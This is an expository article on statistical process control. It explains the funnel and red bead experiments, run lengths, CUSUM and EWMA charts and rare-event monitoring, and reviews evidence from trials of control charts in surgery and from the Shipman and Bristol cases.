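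A small change to the funnel calculation shows how much this matters. Let x(k) be the miss that would occur if nobody adjusted anything, with a constant variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between one miss and the next. Applying Rule 2 leaves a deviation of x(k+1) − x(k), with variance

2σ²(1 − ρ).

When ρ is zero, the variance is 2σ², the doubling Deming described. At ρ = 0.5 the adjustments leave the variance unchanged, and above that they reduce it. At ρ = 0.9 the variance falls to 0.2σ², which cuts the standard deviation by more than half.

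Correcting for only part of each miss works better. If the operator sets the correction at ρ times the miss, the variance becomes σ²(1 − ρ²), which is lower than σ² whenever neighbouring misses are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, partial correction removes a quarter of the variance, while full correction leaves it unchanged.

Singer and Ben-Gal summarize MacGregor's point as a warning that leaving a process alone is right only when it is stationary. The calculation suggests a narrower condition, because a stationary process can also be autocorrelated, and adjusting it then still helps. Deming's advice to leave the process alone holds when its errors are independent of one another, so an operator has to check the record for independence before following it.

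Adjustment makes the process harder to chart. Singer and Ben-Gal simulated a funnel that they corrected by the average of its last two misses, and then changed the distribution of the errors without changing their average. CUSUM and EWMA charts gave no signal in the 250 drops before the change or the 250 after it. Charts that first fitted a model to the dependence between drops gave too many false alarms, and one of the best of them did so on 23 percent of its points even with three-sigma limits.

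Adjusting a process can hide a change from a chart of its output. If a window in a heated room no longer shuts, a good thermostat holds the temperature steady while the boiler burns more fuel, so a chart of the temperature doesn't show the fault. Someone who adjusts a process should therefore chart the adjustments as well as the output. Box and Kramer, whose work Singer and Ben-Gal also describe, proposed combining charting with adjustment by adjusting only after a chart has given a signal.

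### Stable and still bad

Deming's other well-known demonstration uses a bin of red and white beads. He credited the idea to William Boller of Hewlett-Packard and, according to the Deming Institute's *Red Bead Experiment*, began using it in the early 1980s. Blindfolded volunteers play workers who use a paddle to draw beads from the bin, and each red bead counts as a defect. The person playing the manager praises, ranks and scolds the workers according to their results, but this doesn't affect how many red beads they draw.

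In the version in Reshef's *The Red Bead Experiment*, six workers each draw one load of 50 beads a day for four days, giving 24 results. Suppose a fifth of the beads in the bin are red. An average load then has 10 red beads, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.83, and the control limits are about 1.5 and 18.5. One worker may draw 5 red beads and another 16, and neither result would be a signal. On a typical day the best and worst of the six will differ by about 7 beads, although all six are doing the same thing.

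The chart would show a stable process, even though a customer who wanted only white beads would reject almost every load. As Sutherland tells engineering students, a process can be in control while all of its output is defective, meaning that it doesn't meet the customer's specification. The workers cannot change what is in the bin, but managers can buy beads with fewer red ones.

Olsen runs the experiment with small bags of M&M's, counting the red sweets as defects, and quietly gives three students larger bags. The larger bags are a special cause. In every class, at least one of them has produced a point above the upper limit, but in spring 2003 only one of the three did. A point within the limits is therefore weak evidence that a particular result had no special cause.

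Specification limits are older than control limits. Shewhart relates that the makers of interchangeable parts in the late eighteenth century tried to produce exact dimensions, found this too expensive, and by about 1870 were working to an upper and a lower tolerance. An inspector could then accept or reject each finished piece. Control limits, introduced in 1924, are used to judge the process. A piece outside the control limits but within the tolerances is still good enough to sell, but it is a reason to examine the process before it makes worse pieces.

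Using the specification limits as a guide to adjustment is a serious mistake. The pharmacy's pump delivers 50 millilitres on average with a sigma of 1.77. Suppose the pharmacy needs every dose to be between 47 and 53. The pump is stable, but about 9 percent of its doses will miss that range. One day it delivers 54 millilitres, and a pharmacist turns it down by 4. The average dose is now 46, and about 70 percent of the doses are too small. The 54-millilitre dose was unacceptable, but it lay inside the control limits of 44.68 and 55.32, so the pharmacist had no good reason to think the setting was wrong. To keep its doses within the required range, the pharmacy needs a more precise pump.

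## How soon does a chart catch slow drift or a change in rare failures?

If the pharmacy's pump slips out of adjustment, its chart will almost certainly signal eventually, but patients get wrong doses until it does. Statisticians measure the delay by the average run length, the average number of points on a chart up to its first signal. It should be long while the process stays the same, since any signal then is a false alarm, and short once the process has changed.

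### Where 370 comes from

Let p be the chance that a point falls outside the limits, and A the average run length. The chart always uses at least one point. With probability 1 − p that point gives no signal, and the wait starts again from the beginning. So

A = 1 + (1 − p)A, which gives A = 1/p.

If a process hasn't changed and its output is normally distributed, the probability p that a point falls outside three-sigma limits is 0.0027, so a false alarm occurs on average about once every 370 points (1/0.0027). JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* derives the figure this way. It leaves out the Western Electric run rules because they make the chance of a signal depend on earlier points.

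False alarms arrive at irregular intervals. About 24 percent of charts will give one within the first 100 points, and half will within 257.

The same formula gives the delay after a change. Suppose the bakery's loaves become one sigma heavier and average 805 grams. The upper limit of 815 is now only two sigma away, and each loaf has a 2.3 percent chance of falling outside the limits. The average delay is 1/0.0228, or 44 loaves, which is about six weeks for a baker who weighs one loaf a day.

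JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* shows such a delay in simulated colour readings from a printer's daily test page. The average rose by one sigma after the 35th reading, and none of the next 35 readings gave a signal. About 45 percent of charts would miss a one-sigma shift for that long.

Measuring in groups reveals a shift sooner. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* (Phase II is the monitoring period), a chart of averages of five takes about 4.5 groups to reveal a one-sigma shift, or 22 measurements instead of 44. Run rules also shorten the delay, to about 10 points with one common set, according to JMP, but they also cause the extra false alarms described earlier.

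### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart without run rules uses only the current point. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of deviations so that small ones in the same direction add up. The user first converts each measurement x(i) into a number of sigmas from the baseline average μ:

y(i) = (x(i) − μ)/σ.

The chart then keeps one total for upward changes and another for downward changes:

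C⁺(i) = max(0, C⁺(i−1) + y(i) − k)

C⁻(i) = max(0, C⁻(i−1) − y(i) − k).

Both totals start at zero and can't fall below it. The constant k is an allowance subtracted at every point, and users normally set it to half the shift, in sigmas, that they want to find quickly. The chart signals when either total exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

In the bakery, where sigma is 5 grams, a loaf of 806 grams is 1.2 sigma above average and adds 0.7 to the upper total. While the process is unchanged, the average step is −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the loaves become one sigma heavier, the average step becomes +0.5, and the total takes roughly ten loaves to climb from zero to 5.

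*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings with a sigma of 5. Their average rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading, but every reading stays between the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65. The upper CUSUM is 0.14 after the seventh reading, then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. It falls just short of signalling at the eleventh reading and signals at the twelfth.

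The chapter also estimates the new average from the CUSUM. It divides the total by the number of points since the total was last zero, adds back the allowance and converts to the original units:

50 + 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 5.91/11 = 55.2.

The total was last at zero at the first reading, so six of the eleven points came from before the shift, which makes the estimate somewhat low.

After a repair, when the fault may still be there, the user can also give a CUSUM a head start by setting both totals to h/2 instead of zero. If the process is still one sigma off, the average delay before detection falls from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430.

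### Averaging with fading weights

The EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) takes a different route to the same end. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959. Each plotted value z(i) mixes the newest measurement with the previous plotted value:

z(i) = λx(i) + (1 − λ)z(i−1), starting from z(0) = μ.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest measurement. With λ = 0.2, the latest loaf counts for 20 percent of the plotted value, the one before it for 16 percent, the one before that for 12.8 percent, and so on. With λ = 1, only the latest loaf counts, and the chart becomes an ordinary Shewhart chart.

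Averaging reduces the scatter, so the limits can be much narrower. After the first few points they settle at

μ ± L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)),

where L plays the part of the "three" in three sigma. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the bakery's limits are 795.1 and 804.9 grams, compared with 785 and 815 for single loaves.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the values of λ that give the shortest delay for a given shift. For a chart with a false alarm every 500 points, the best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a sigma, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma, and 0.36 for two. Textbooks had usually recommended values between 0.25 and 0.5, which suited only the larger shifts.

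### Which chart is faster?

The table gives the average number of points to a signal, as calculated in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA has λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

| Shift in the average | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
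| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it gives fewer false alarms. A strict comparison would use equal false alarm rates, as Kao did in an early Stanford report, *Comparison of Several Procedures for Process Control*. When Lucas and Saccucci set the false alarm rates of a Shewhart chart and an EWMA chart to one in 500 points, the Shewhart chart took 54.6 points on average to detect a one-sigma shift and the EWMA chart took 10.9.

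The Shewhart chart catches a shift sooner than the CUSUM once the shift exceeds a little over 2.5 sigma. After a three-sigma shift, the process average is on the Shewhart limit, so each point has an even chance of falling outside and the average delay is two points. The CUSUM rises by an average of only 2.5 per point and must pass 5 to signal. If it starts at zero, it signals on the first point only when that reading is more than 5.5 sigma from the original average.

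For this reason many users run a Shewhart chart together with a CUSUM or EWMA. But each chart adds its own false alarms. Adding a three-sigma chart to the CUSUM in the table would cut the interval between false alarms to a little over 200 points. Lucas and Saccucci recommend Shewhart limits of 4 to 4.5 sigma when the chart is used with an EWMA. A chart with four-sigma limits alone gives a false alarm only about once in 16,000 points, yet it still has an 84 percent chance of catching a five-sigma shift at the first point.

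The CUSUM and EWMA detect shifts about equally fast, so Lucas and Saccucci advise companies to keep whichever they already use. The EWMA has one small weakness. If it is near its lower limit when the process shifts upward, it must first climb back to the centre, which in one of their examples lengthens the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10 points to 13. A CUSUM avoids this because its upper total can't go below zero.

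Researchers have also proposed charts that smooth the smoothed values a second or third time. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found that a plain EWMA with a suitable λ does about as well as these charts when the shift is present from the start, and much better when the shift begins after the chart has been running for a while.

Using past measurements helps less when a production run is short. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compared charts for such runs and found that, when the measurements were fairly variable, an EWMA chart's average delay was 15 to 40 percent shorter than a Shewhart chart's for shifts of 1 to 5 percent in the ratio. The two charts were equally fast for shifts of 10 percent or more.

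These charts can detect a change in spread as well as in average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a method that takes the square root of each reading's distance from the average, which tends to grow when the process becomes more variable. If sigma rises by 50 percent, a CUSUM of these square roots signals after 19 points on average, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of the same numbers with the same false alarm rate.

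All these run lengths assume the user knows the true average and sigma, but in practice the user estimates both from a baseline. With a baseline of 25 small groups, the estimate of sigma will be more than 10 percent too low about one time in ten. Limits that should be at three sigma are then at 2.7 or less, and a false alarm comes on average every 144 points or sooner, instead of every 370. Users can widen the limits to guard against this, but the chart will then take slightly longer to detect a real change.

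### A drift of a twentieth of a sigma

Suppose the spring in the bakery's old scale weakens so that the loaves get a quarter of a gram lighter each day. Since sigma is 5 grams, their weight drifts by 0.05 sigma per day. The baker checks one finished loaf a day on a second, accurate scale.

Leave out the random variation for a moment. On day i the loaf is 0.05i sigma too light, so the lower CUSUM changes by 0.05i − 0.5. For the first ten days the allowance cancels the drift and the total stays at zero. After that the daily additions are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on, and after m such additions the total is

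0.05 × m(m + 1)/2.

The CUSUM is 4.55 on day 23 and 5.25 on day 24, so it signals on day 24, when the loaves are 6 grams light. A single loaf reaches the three-sigma limit on day 60 and passes it on day 61, when the loaves are more than 15 grams light.

Random variation usually makes both charts signal earlier, and the effect is larger for the Shewhart chart. A loaf that is light by chance as well as from the drift may cross the limit long before the average does. About half of Shewhart charts would have signalled by day 31. The CUSUM still tends to signal first, but its real lead is well under 37 days.

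Slower drifts are harder to catch. At a tenth of that speed, again without random variation, the CUSUM total stays at zero for 100 days and the chart signals on day 145. A smaller k would start the count earlier, but h would then have to rise to keep false alarms rare. The baker must also keep the target at 800 grams, because a baseline recalculated from recent loaves can move with the drift and hide it.

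### A thousand charts at once

A factory with a thousand three-sigma charts will average 1,000 × 0.0027, or 2.7, false alarms per period when nothing has changed. If the charts are independent, 93 percent of periods will have at least one false alarm. If one of the thousand processes then shifts by three sigma, its chart has a 50 percent chance of signalling in the next period. The factory can therefore expect an average of 0.5 real signals and 2.7 false ones in that period, so about one signal in six would be real.

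Widening the limits reduces false alarms but greatly delays detection. If the factory plots a point on each chart every day and wants only one false alarm a year across all thousand charts, it must set the limits at about 4.7 sigma. A chart would then take an average of 22 days to detect a three-sigma shift, instead of two, and nearly 9,000 days to detect a one-sigma shift.

The CUSUM's delays grow much less. By a standard approximation, each increase of 1 in h multiplies the interval between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two points to the delay for a one-sigma shift. The factory could meet the same target by raising h from 5 to about 11.6. It would then detect a one-sigma shift in about 24 days instead of 10, and a three-sigma shift in about five. With this many charts, the CUSUM is faster even for shifts that a Shewhart chart would catch first if the factory ran only one chart.

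### When failures are rare

If a plant tests 1,000 sealed jars a day and one in 10,000 leaks, inspectors will find a leak about every ten days. If the rate doubles, they will find one about every five days, but 82 percent of days will still have no leak, compared with 90 percent before.

A daily p-chart for these jars has its upper limit at 1.05 leaks, so it signals on days with two or more leaks. That happens every 214 days on average if the process is unchanged and every 57 days if the leak rate has doubled, so a signal is only weak evidence that anything has changed.

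The plant can combine days to get more leaks per point. If N is the expected number of leaks in a period at the old rate, the standard deviation is about √N and the upper three-sigma limit is N + 3√N. Doubling the rate raises the expected number to 2N, which equals the limit when N is 9. Each point would then need 90 days of tests, and the chart would still have only about an even chance of signaling a doubled rate at the first point that falls entirely after the change.

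The alternative is to chart the gaps between failures. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter in the online textbook for health services, does this for 2,193 births, in 16 of which the baby showed signs of having lacked oxygen. Two-week counts are mostly zero, and a p-chart of them has no usable lower limit. A g-chart instead plots the number of births between one case and the next. If the average gap is g, the limits are

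g ± 3 × √(g(g + 1)).

A run of at least 518 births without a case would signal an improvement in this record. One short gap can never signal that things have got worse, because the lower limit is always below zero, so the chapter advises keeping the p-chart alongside. Gaps also have a very lopsided distribution, so about 1.8 percent of them will exceed the upper limit by chance, nearly seven times the usual false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent for a bell curve.

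To find an increase in failures, a CUSUM of the gaps works better. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, updates the total after each failure by

C(i) = max(0, C(i−1) + k − X(i)),

where X(i) is the time since the previous failure. Short gaps raise the total and long ones lower it. Bourke's example is a machine that normally breaks down every 50 hours. For a chart that should detect a doubling and give a false alarm once in 100 breakdowns, Bourke's tables lead to k = 38 hours and h = 180 hours. A gap of 25 hours then adds 13 to the total. After the rate doubles, the chart takes 12.6 breakdowns on average to signal, or about 315 hours.

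Applied to the jars, the same tables show how the delay depends on the false alarms that the plant will accept.

| Average interval between false alarms | Leaks before a doubling gives a signal | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 leaks (1,000 days) | 12.6 | 63 |
| 300 leaks (3,000 days) | 17.3 | 87 |
| 500 leaks (5,000 days) | 19.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 leaks (10,000 days) | 23.0 | 115 |

So it takes about 100 days to detect a doubling if the plant allows only one false alarm in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. That is a strict standard for a single chart, but a company with a thousand such charts would still get a false alarm every five days. A plant with only one chart could accept more frequent false alarms and detect the change in two months or less.

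The delay depends on the number of leaks, so the plant can shorten it by testing more jars. Testing 10,000 jars a day would cut the delay from 99 days to about ten. Larger changes also show up sooner. With a false alarm every 100 leaks, the chart detects a tenfold rise in about four days and a 50% rise in about 140.

Bourke's calculations assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate until the change. When Bourke simulated gaps between failures that were moderately more variable than this assumption implies, the interval between false alarms on one chart fell from 100 failures to 44. Leaks that come in bursts could have this effect.

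### What zero failures can prove

Sometimes there are no failures to chart. Suppose n independent trials each have the same chance p of failure. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the plant tests 1,000 jars and none leaks, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 jars without a leak, or 30 days of tests. Ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take more than eight years.

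The trials must be independent. If all 1,000 jars came from one batch of lids, they may show only that this batch was good, and the next batch could be much worse.

The bound also applies to the average rate over all the trials. A fault that began on the last of the 30 days could have appeared in only 1,000 jars, so for that day alone the plant can rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the bound for the whole month.

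## How well have control charts worked in practice?

The delays calculated so far are how long charts should take to signal a change. Whether charts have improved products and services also depends on what people do after a signal.

### Factories before and after 1945

Some of the best early figures are still Shewhart's own, from the telephone trial in which the average defect rate fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent, though the trial had no comparison group. *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control, says that staff at Western Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories confirmed that the methods were sound, but it gives no measurements. Other American companies were slow to adopt the methods. Most engineers felt that their own situation was different, and by 1937 only about a dozen mass-production industries used them routinely.

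The Second World War changed this. The American Standards Association published standards for control charts in 1941 and 1942 at the War Department's request, and universities trained military suppliers' staff to use them. The chapter credits the methods with keeping wartime goods reliable and affordable, and notes that production of military aircraft rose from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943.

That is weak evidence for the charts. The figure counts aircraft, not defects, and the government was also paying for new factories and workers. The armed forces also adopted sampling inspection in these years, which means testing part of each delivery and rejecting all of it if too many items fail. Even a documented fall in defects would therefore not show how much the charts had contributed.

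Most American manufacturers gave up the methods after the war. Many of the women who had staffed the inspection departments left, the veterans who replaced them had no training in the charts, and companies could sell everything they made anyway. Deming concluded that the techniques would not last without managers who supported them, and agreed to lecture in Japan in 1950 only if he could speak to top executives first. Japanese goods improved enormously over the following decades. But Japanese companies also set up quality circles, in which workers and foremen solved problems together, and designed products that tolerated variation better, so we cannot tell from this history how much the charts contributed.

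### A sample that should not change

Control charts came to health care through laboratories, according to *Application of statistical process control in healthcare improvement* (Thor, Lundberg and colleagues, 2007). Levey and Jennings introduced them to clinical laboratories in 1950, and the usual daily chart is still named after them.

A hospital laboratory that measures blood sugar can't easily tell from its patients' results whether its instrument has drifted, because those results depend on who is ill. So the staff also measure a control sample, taken from a large stable batch, and chart the result. Suppose the control sample averages 5.0 millimoles per litre with a sigma of 0.1. A reading of 5.4 is four sigma above average, although it would be unremarkable in a patient. Since the control sample should be the same every day, the staff can look for the cause in the instrument, the reagents,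 the sample's handling, or the sample itself.

Many laboratories used limits of two sigma, which caused a lot of false alarms. If a laboratory measures two control samples with each batch of patients' samples, the chance that at least one falls outside two sigma is 1 − 0.954², or about 9 percent, even when nothing is wrong. In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues proposed treating a result beyond two sigma only as a warning. After a warning, staff check five other rules and hold back the patients' results if the controls break any of them.

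| Control results | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|
| One beyond three sigma | A large error of either kind below |
| Two in a row beyond two sigma on the same side | A shift in the average |
| One above +2 sigma and one below −2 sigma in the same batch | Greater scatter |
| Four in a row beyond one sigma on the same side | A smaller shift, or drift |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the average | A smaller shift, or drift |

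Most of these resemble the Western Electric rules. The third is a useful addition because a worn pipette that delivers uneven amounts needs a different repair from a calibration that has shifted.

Control charts suit laboratories unusually well, because the staff understand the chemistry of the test and can hold its input constant while everything else varies. But the chart covers only what happens to the control sample, so it will not show that a nurse put the wrong name on a tube, or that a drug in one patient's blood interfered with the test.

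Drug manufacturers can't hold their raw materials constant in this way. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2011 guidance on process validation, they should design a process, show that it works at commercial scale, and then keep checking it for as long as they make the drug. The guidance recommends that a statistician or someone trained in statistical process control plan this last stage, called continued process verification. The few batches a company makes to qualify a process can't show the effects of every later delivery of raw material or every worn part. A chart of the active ingredient in each batch can show the average moving towards a specification limit while every batch still passes. But a plant that makes 25 batches a year needs a year to collect a minimal baseline. The guidance gives sensible reasons for the practice, but no figures for how many bad batches it prevents.

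### Two trials in surgery

The most direct evidence that charts can help comes from French hospitals. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, randomly assigned 20 surgical departments to use control charts and 20 to continue with usual care. They studied 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery, comparing results from 2014–15, before the charts were introduced, with those from 2017–18.

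Every quarter, the first 20 departments received p-charts of deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications for each type of operation. A signal was either one point beyond three sigma or two of three successive points beyond two sigma. In each department, a surgeon and a colleague also attended three training days, led team meetings about the results, hung posters in the operating room and kept a log of changes in care.

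The last column of the table compares the change in the chart hospitals with the change in the control hospitals, after adjusting for differences between patients. It is a ratio of odds, and a value below 1 favours the charts.

| Outcome within 30 days | Chart hospitals, before and after | Control hospitals, before and after | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major adverse event | 10.9% to 11.1% | 11.0% to 12.0% | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) |
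| Death | 1.6% to 1.4% | 1.6% to 1.7% | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) |
| Intensive care stay | 5.7% to 5.6% | 5.6% to 5.9% | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) |
| Repeat operation | 4.2% to 4.5% | 4.4% to 5.0% | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) |
| Severe complication | 3.9% to 4.3% | 4.1% to 4.7% | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.07) |

Duclos and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented one major adverse event for every 114 patients, and 93 deaths in total, though the interval for deaths prevented runs from 2 to 183.

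The overall rate of adverse events did not fall in the chart hospitals. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of an event fell by 5 percent in these hospitals and rose by 7 percent in the control hospitals, so more than half of the effect comes from the control hospitals getting worse. The comparison is still fair if something made surgery riskier everywhere, but it would be less fair if the two groups had changed how they recorded complications, which Duclos and colleagues acknowledge is possible. They consider the records of deaths, intensive care stays and repeat operations reliable.

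It is also doubtful that the signals caused most of the benefit. Each hospital had 28 charts, one for each combination of seven types of operation and four outcomes, which gave 224 points over the eight quarters. The median hospital had three signals in that time, some of them for improvements. If the points followed a bell curve, the two rules would produce a little over one signal per hospital by chance. Each department logged an average of 20 changes in care, so most of those changes probably did not begin with a signal.

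Duclos and colleagues concede that the meetings, the training or the attention may have helped, rather than the charts. Testing this would have required a third group of hospitals that held the meetings but had no charts. The nine departments that followed the programme most closely improved the most, but a well-run department may be better both at following programmes and at surgery. The 40 departments were the first to respond among 134 eligible ones, so they may have been unusually keen.

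An American trial had nearly the opposite result. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (2022) added weekly control charts to the existing infection surveillance at 29 community hospitals. Every three months, another group of procedures switched to the charts, in an order a computer chose at random. The trial covered 237,704 procedures between 2016 and 2020. Epidemiologists reviewed the charts' signals without knowing which hospital they came from.

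The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the traditional methods. Those investigations identified 458 infections in which staff had neglected at least two recommended precautions, compared with 120 under the traditional methods. Yet infections followed 0.87 percent of operations with the charts and 0.79 percent without them. The adjusted ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30, so the trial showed no sign of a benefit, and a large benefit is unlikely.

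In the American hospitals, the charts found more problems and the investigations found faults in care, but this did not lead to fewer infections. The French hospitals had few signals and made many changes. What a team does with its results probably matters more than how many signals it receives, although the two trials differ in too many ways to prove this. It was also harder for the charts to show a benefit in the American trial, because the hospitals without charts already had experts looking for outbreaks.

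### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask whether monitoring could have revealed them sooner. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients before the police arrested him in 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the CUSUM to the old records. Patients differ far more than telephones do, so this method compares the deaths in each period with the number to be expected from the patients' own risks. If O is the number of deaths and E the expected number, a test for a doubled death rate adds

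O × ln 2 − E

to a running total. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely O deaths are under a doubled rate than under the normal one, assuming that deaths occur independently. With 10 expected deaths, 10 actual deaths change the total by −3.1 and 20 change it by +3.9. A signal occurs when the total crosses a boundary.

For Bristol, the test could have given an alarm after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001) had claimed in *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* that control charts could have provided a basis for action as early as 1987, but their own charts do not support that date for Bristol. The charts compare the death rates of about a dozen hospitals in three periods. Bristol is within the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and exceeds the upper limit only in 1991–95. The 1984–87 chart does show too many deaths at another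 hospital, whose death rate later fell below the lower limit.

Mohammed and colleagues date outside action on Bristol to 1998, so an alarm in the early 1990s could still have led to action several years earlier. But someone would have had to be monitoring infant heart surgery and to have treated the signal as more than a run of unusually sick babies.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that a control chart would have raised the alarm about Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors chosen for comparison. The earlier date has attracted more attention because it is 13 years before his arrest. But *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) calls this detection only theoretical, because nobody had compiled the death rates of individual family doctors. The reconstruction used data from an investigator who, after the conviction, counted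 the death certificates Shipman had signed for patients who died at home or at his practice. An official looking for trouble in 1985 would not have known to count those deaths.

A better test is to monitor many doctors at once without singling one out. The public inquiry into Shipman commissioned such a study of 1,009 family doctors, using death records from 1993 to 1999. Even after adjustment for age, annual death rates among the doctors' patients varied more than 30-fold. The statisticians therefore widened the range they treated as normal, to allow for differences between patients that the records did not show.

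Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reports that 33 doctors, again including Shipman, crossed a different threshold. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so similar rates nationwide would have meant investigating between 320 and 880 doctors over seven years.

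According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, a control chart would probably have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but the signal would not have shown that he was a murderer. An investigator would have had to visit the practice, rule out the care homes as an explanation, and then consider one that few people would have thought of. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

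*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* retrospectively applied the same kind of test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts and compared the alerts with the state's published list of hospitals with high death rates. The test gave six yearly alerts at three hospitals, and the state had listed five at two hospitals. The similar totals are encouraging, but the state's list comes from the same kind of death records, so agreement with it doesn't show that any of these hospitals gave poor care.

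### What the reviews found

Hospitals have published hundreds of control charts, but few studies have tested whether the charts helped. A recent review by Bethune, Salmon and colleagues, *Use of statistical process control in quality improvement projects in abdominal surgery* (2024), found that these surgical projects had made only limited use of the method. *Statistical process control* (2024), an overview from Cambridge University Press, is more favourable. It describes the method as intuitive, practical and robust, and supports this with case studies.

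The older and broader review by Thor and colleagues also consisted mostly of case studies. Of its 57 studies, 28 were case studies and 23 were tutorials with a case attached. Only 22 set out to test whether the charts were useful. Four studies had some kind of control group, but staff received a control chart in only one of these, as a minor part of a larger programme. Thor and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the charts were a powerful and versatile tool. The successes they collected are real, but hospitals have little reason to publish articles about charts that did not help.

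One of the better cases came from Glasgow, where hospitals sent staff monthly charts of infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Infections began to fall two months later, and the investigators could find no other explanation. Curran and colleagues then tested the idea in a randomised trial on British hospital wards, published in 2008. Infections fell on the wards that received charts, which alone would have suggested that the charts had worked again. But infections also fell on the wards that did not receive charts, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

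The other 35 studies in the review used the chart to judge some other change. A children's emergency department, for example, used one to show that fewer blood samples were contaminated after staff adopted a new way of drawing them. This use is legitimate, and possibly the one that suits charts best in hospitals, but the benefit to patients comes from the new technique. Marang-van de Mheen and Woodcock (2023) add that unless a project was designed to test whether a change worked, its chart cannot support the claim that it did.

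Training people to make control charts does not guarantee better care either. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned English hospitals to receive control chart training immediately or later. Nearly all the trainees who returned feedback forms intended to change their behaviour. But the share of graphs in hospital board papers that were control charts rose by 29 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 30 points in those still waiting, probably because a national campaign was already promoting the charts. The trial included only 15 hospitals, so it could have missed a sizeable effect, and it did not measure patient outcomes.

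### Have factories outgrown the charts?

In 1998 the statistician Bert Gunter argued that the control chart, which he respected but considered ancient, no longer suited modern production and services. A factory that once measured five parts an hour may now have sensors that take thousands of readings a minute, and it can often measure the causes of variation directly.

William Woodall replied in 2000 that control charts were still useful as one part of a wider strategy. He partly blamed researchers, who designed ever more refined charts for the monitoring period but neglected the baseline period and practical questions such as what to measure and how to form subgroups.

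In *Discussion*, a published comment on Woodall's article, Steiner and MacKay asked whether control charting works and answered, from their own experience, "not very well and not very often". They were referring to its classic purpose of reducing variation by finding and removing one cause after another. Signals come at unpredictable times, and a factory with few spare staff may have nobody free to follow them up. The cause may also lie many steps upstream of the chart. Steiner and MacKay suggested recording a wide range of process inputs along with the output, so that engineers could search for causes when they had time.

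They thought control charts and a simpler rival perhaps both belonged to the "horse and buggy age" as ways of adjusting a process, given the advances in automatic control. They were less critical of using charts to show customers that a process is stable, but this use can also go wrong. One supplier of car pulleys satisfied its customer by enclosing a control chart with every shipment, but every chart was a photocopy of the same early study.

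This criticism is more damaging than Gunter's because a faster or more sensitive chart would not address it. But it is the opinion of two university statisticians, not the result of a survey, so it doesn't show how often charts fail.

Recent papers suggest that charts have spread in health care despite these doubts. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe statistical process control tools as widely used there. Researchers have even charted the accuracy of clinical prediction models, including one that predicts blood-culture results (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*). Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, agree that the charts are common, but warn that users of the individuals chart often violate its assumption that every point summarises the same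 number of observations. If a hospital treats 40 patients one month and 90 the next, for example, the chart's limits will be wrong.

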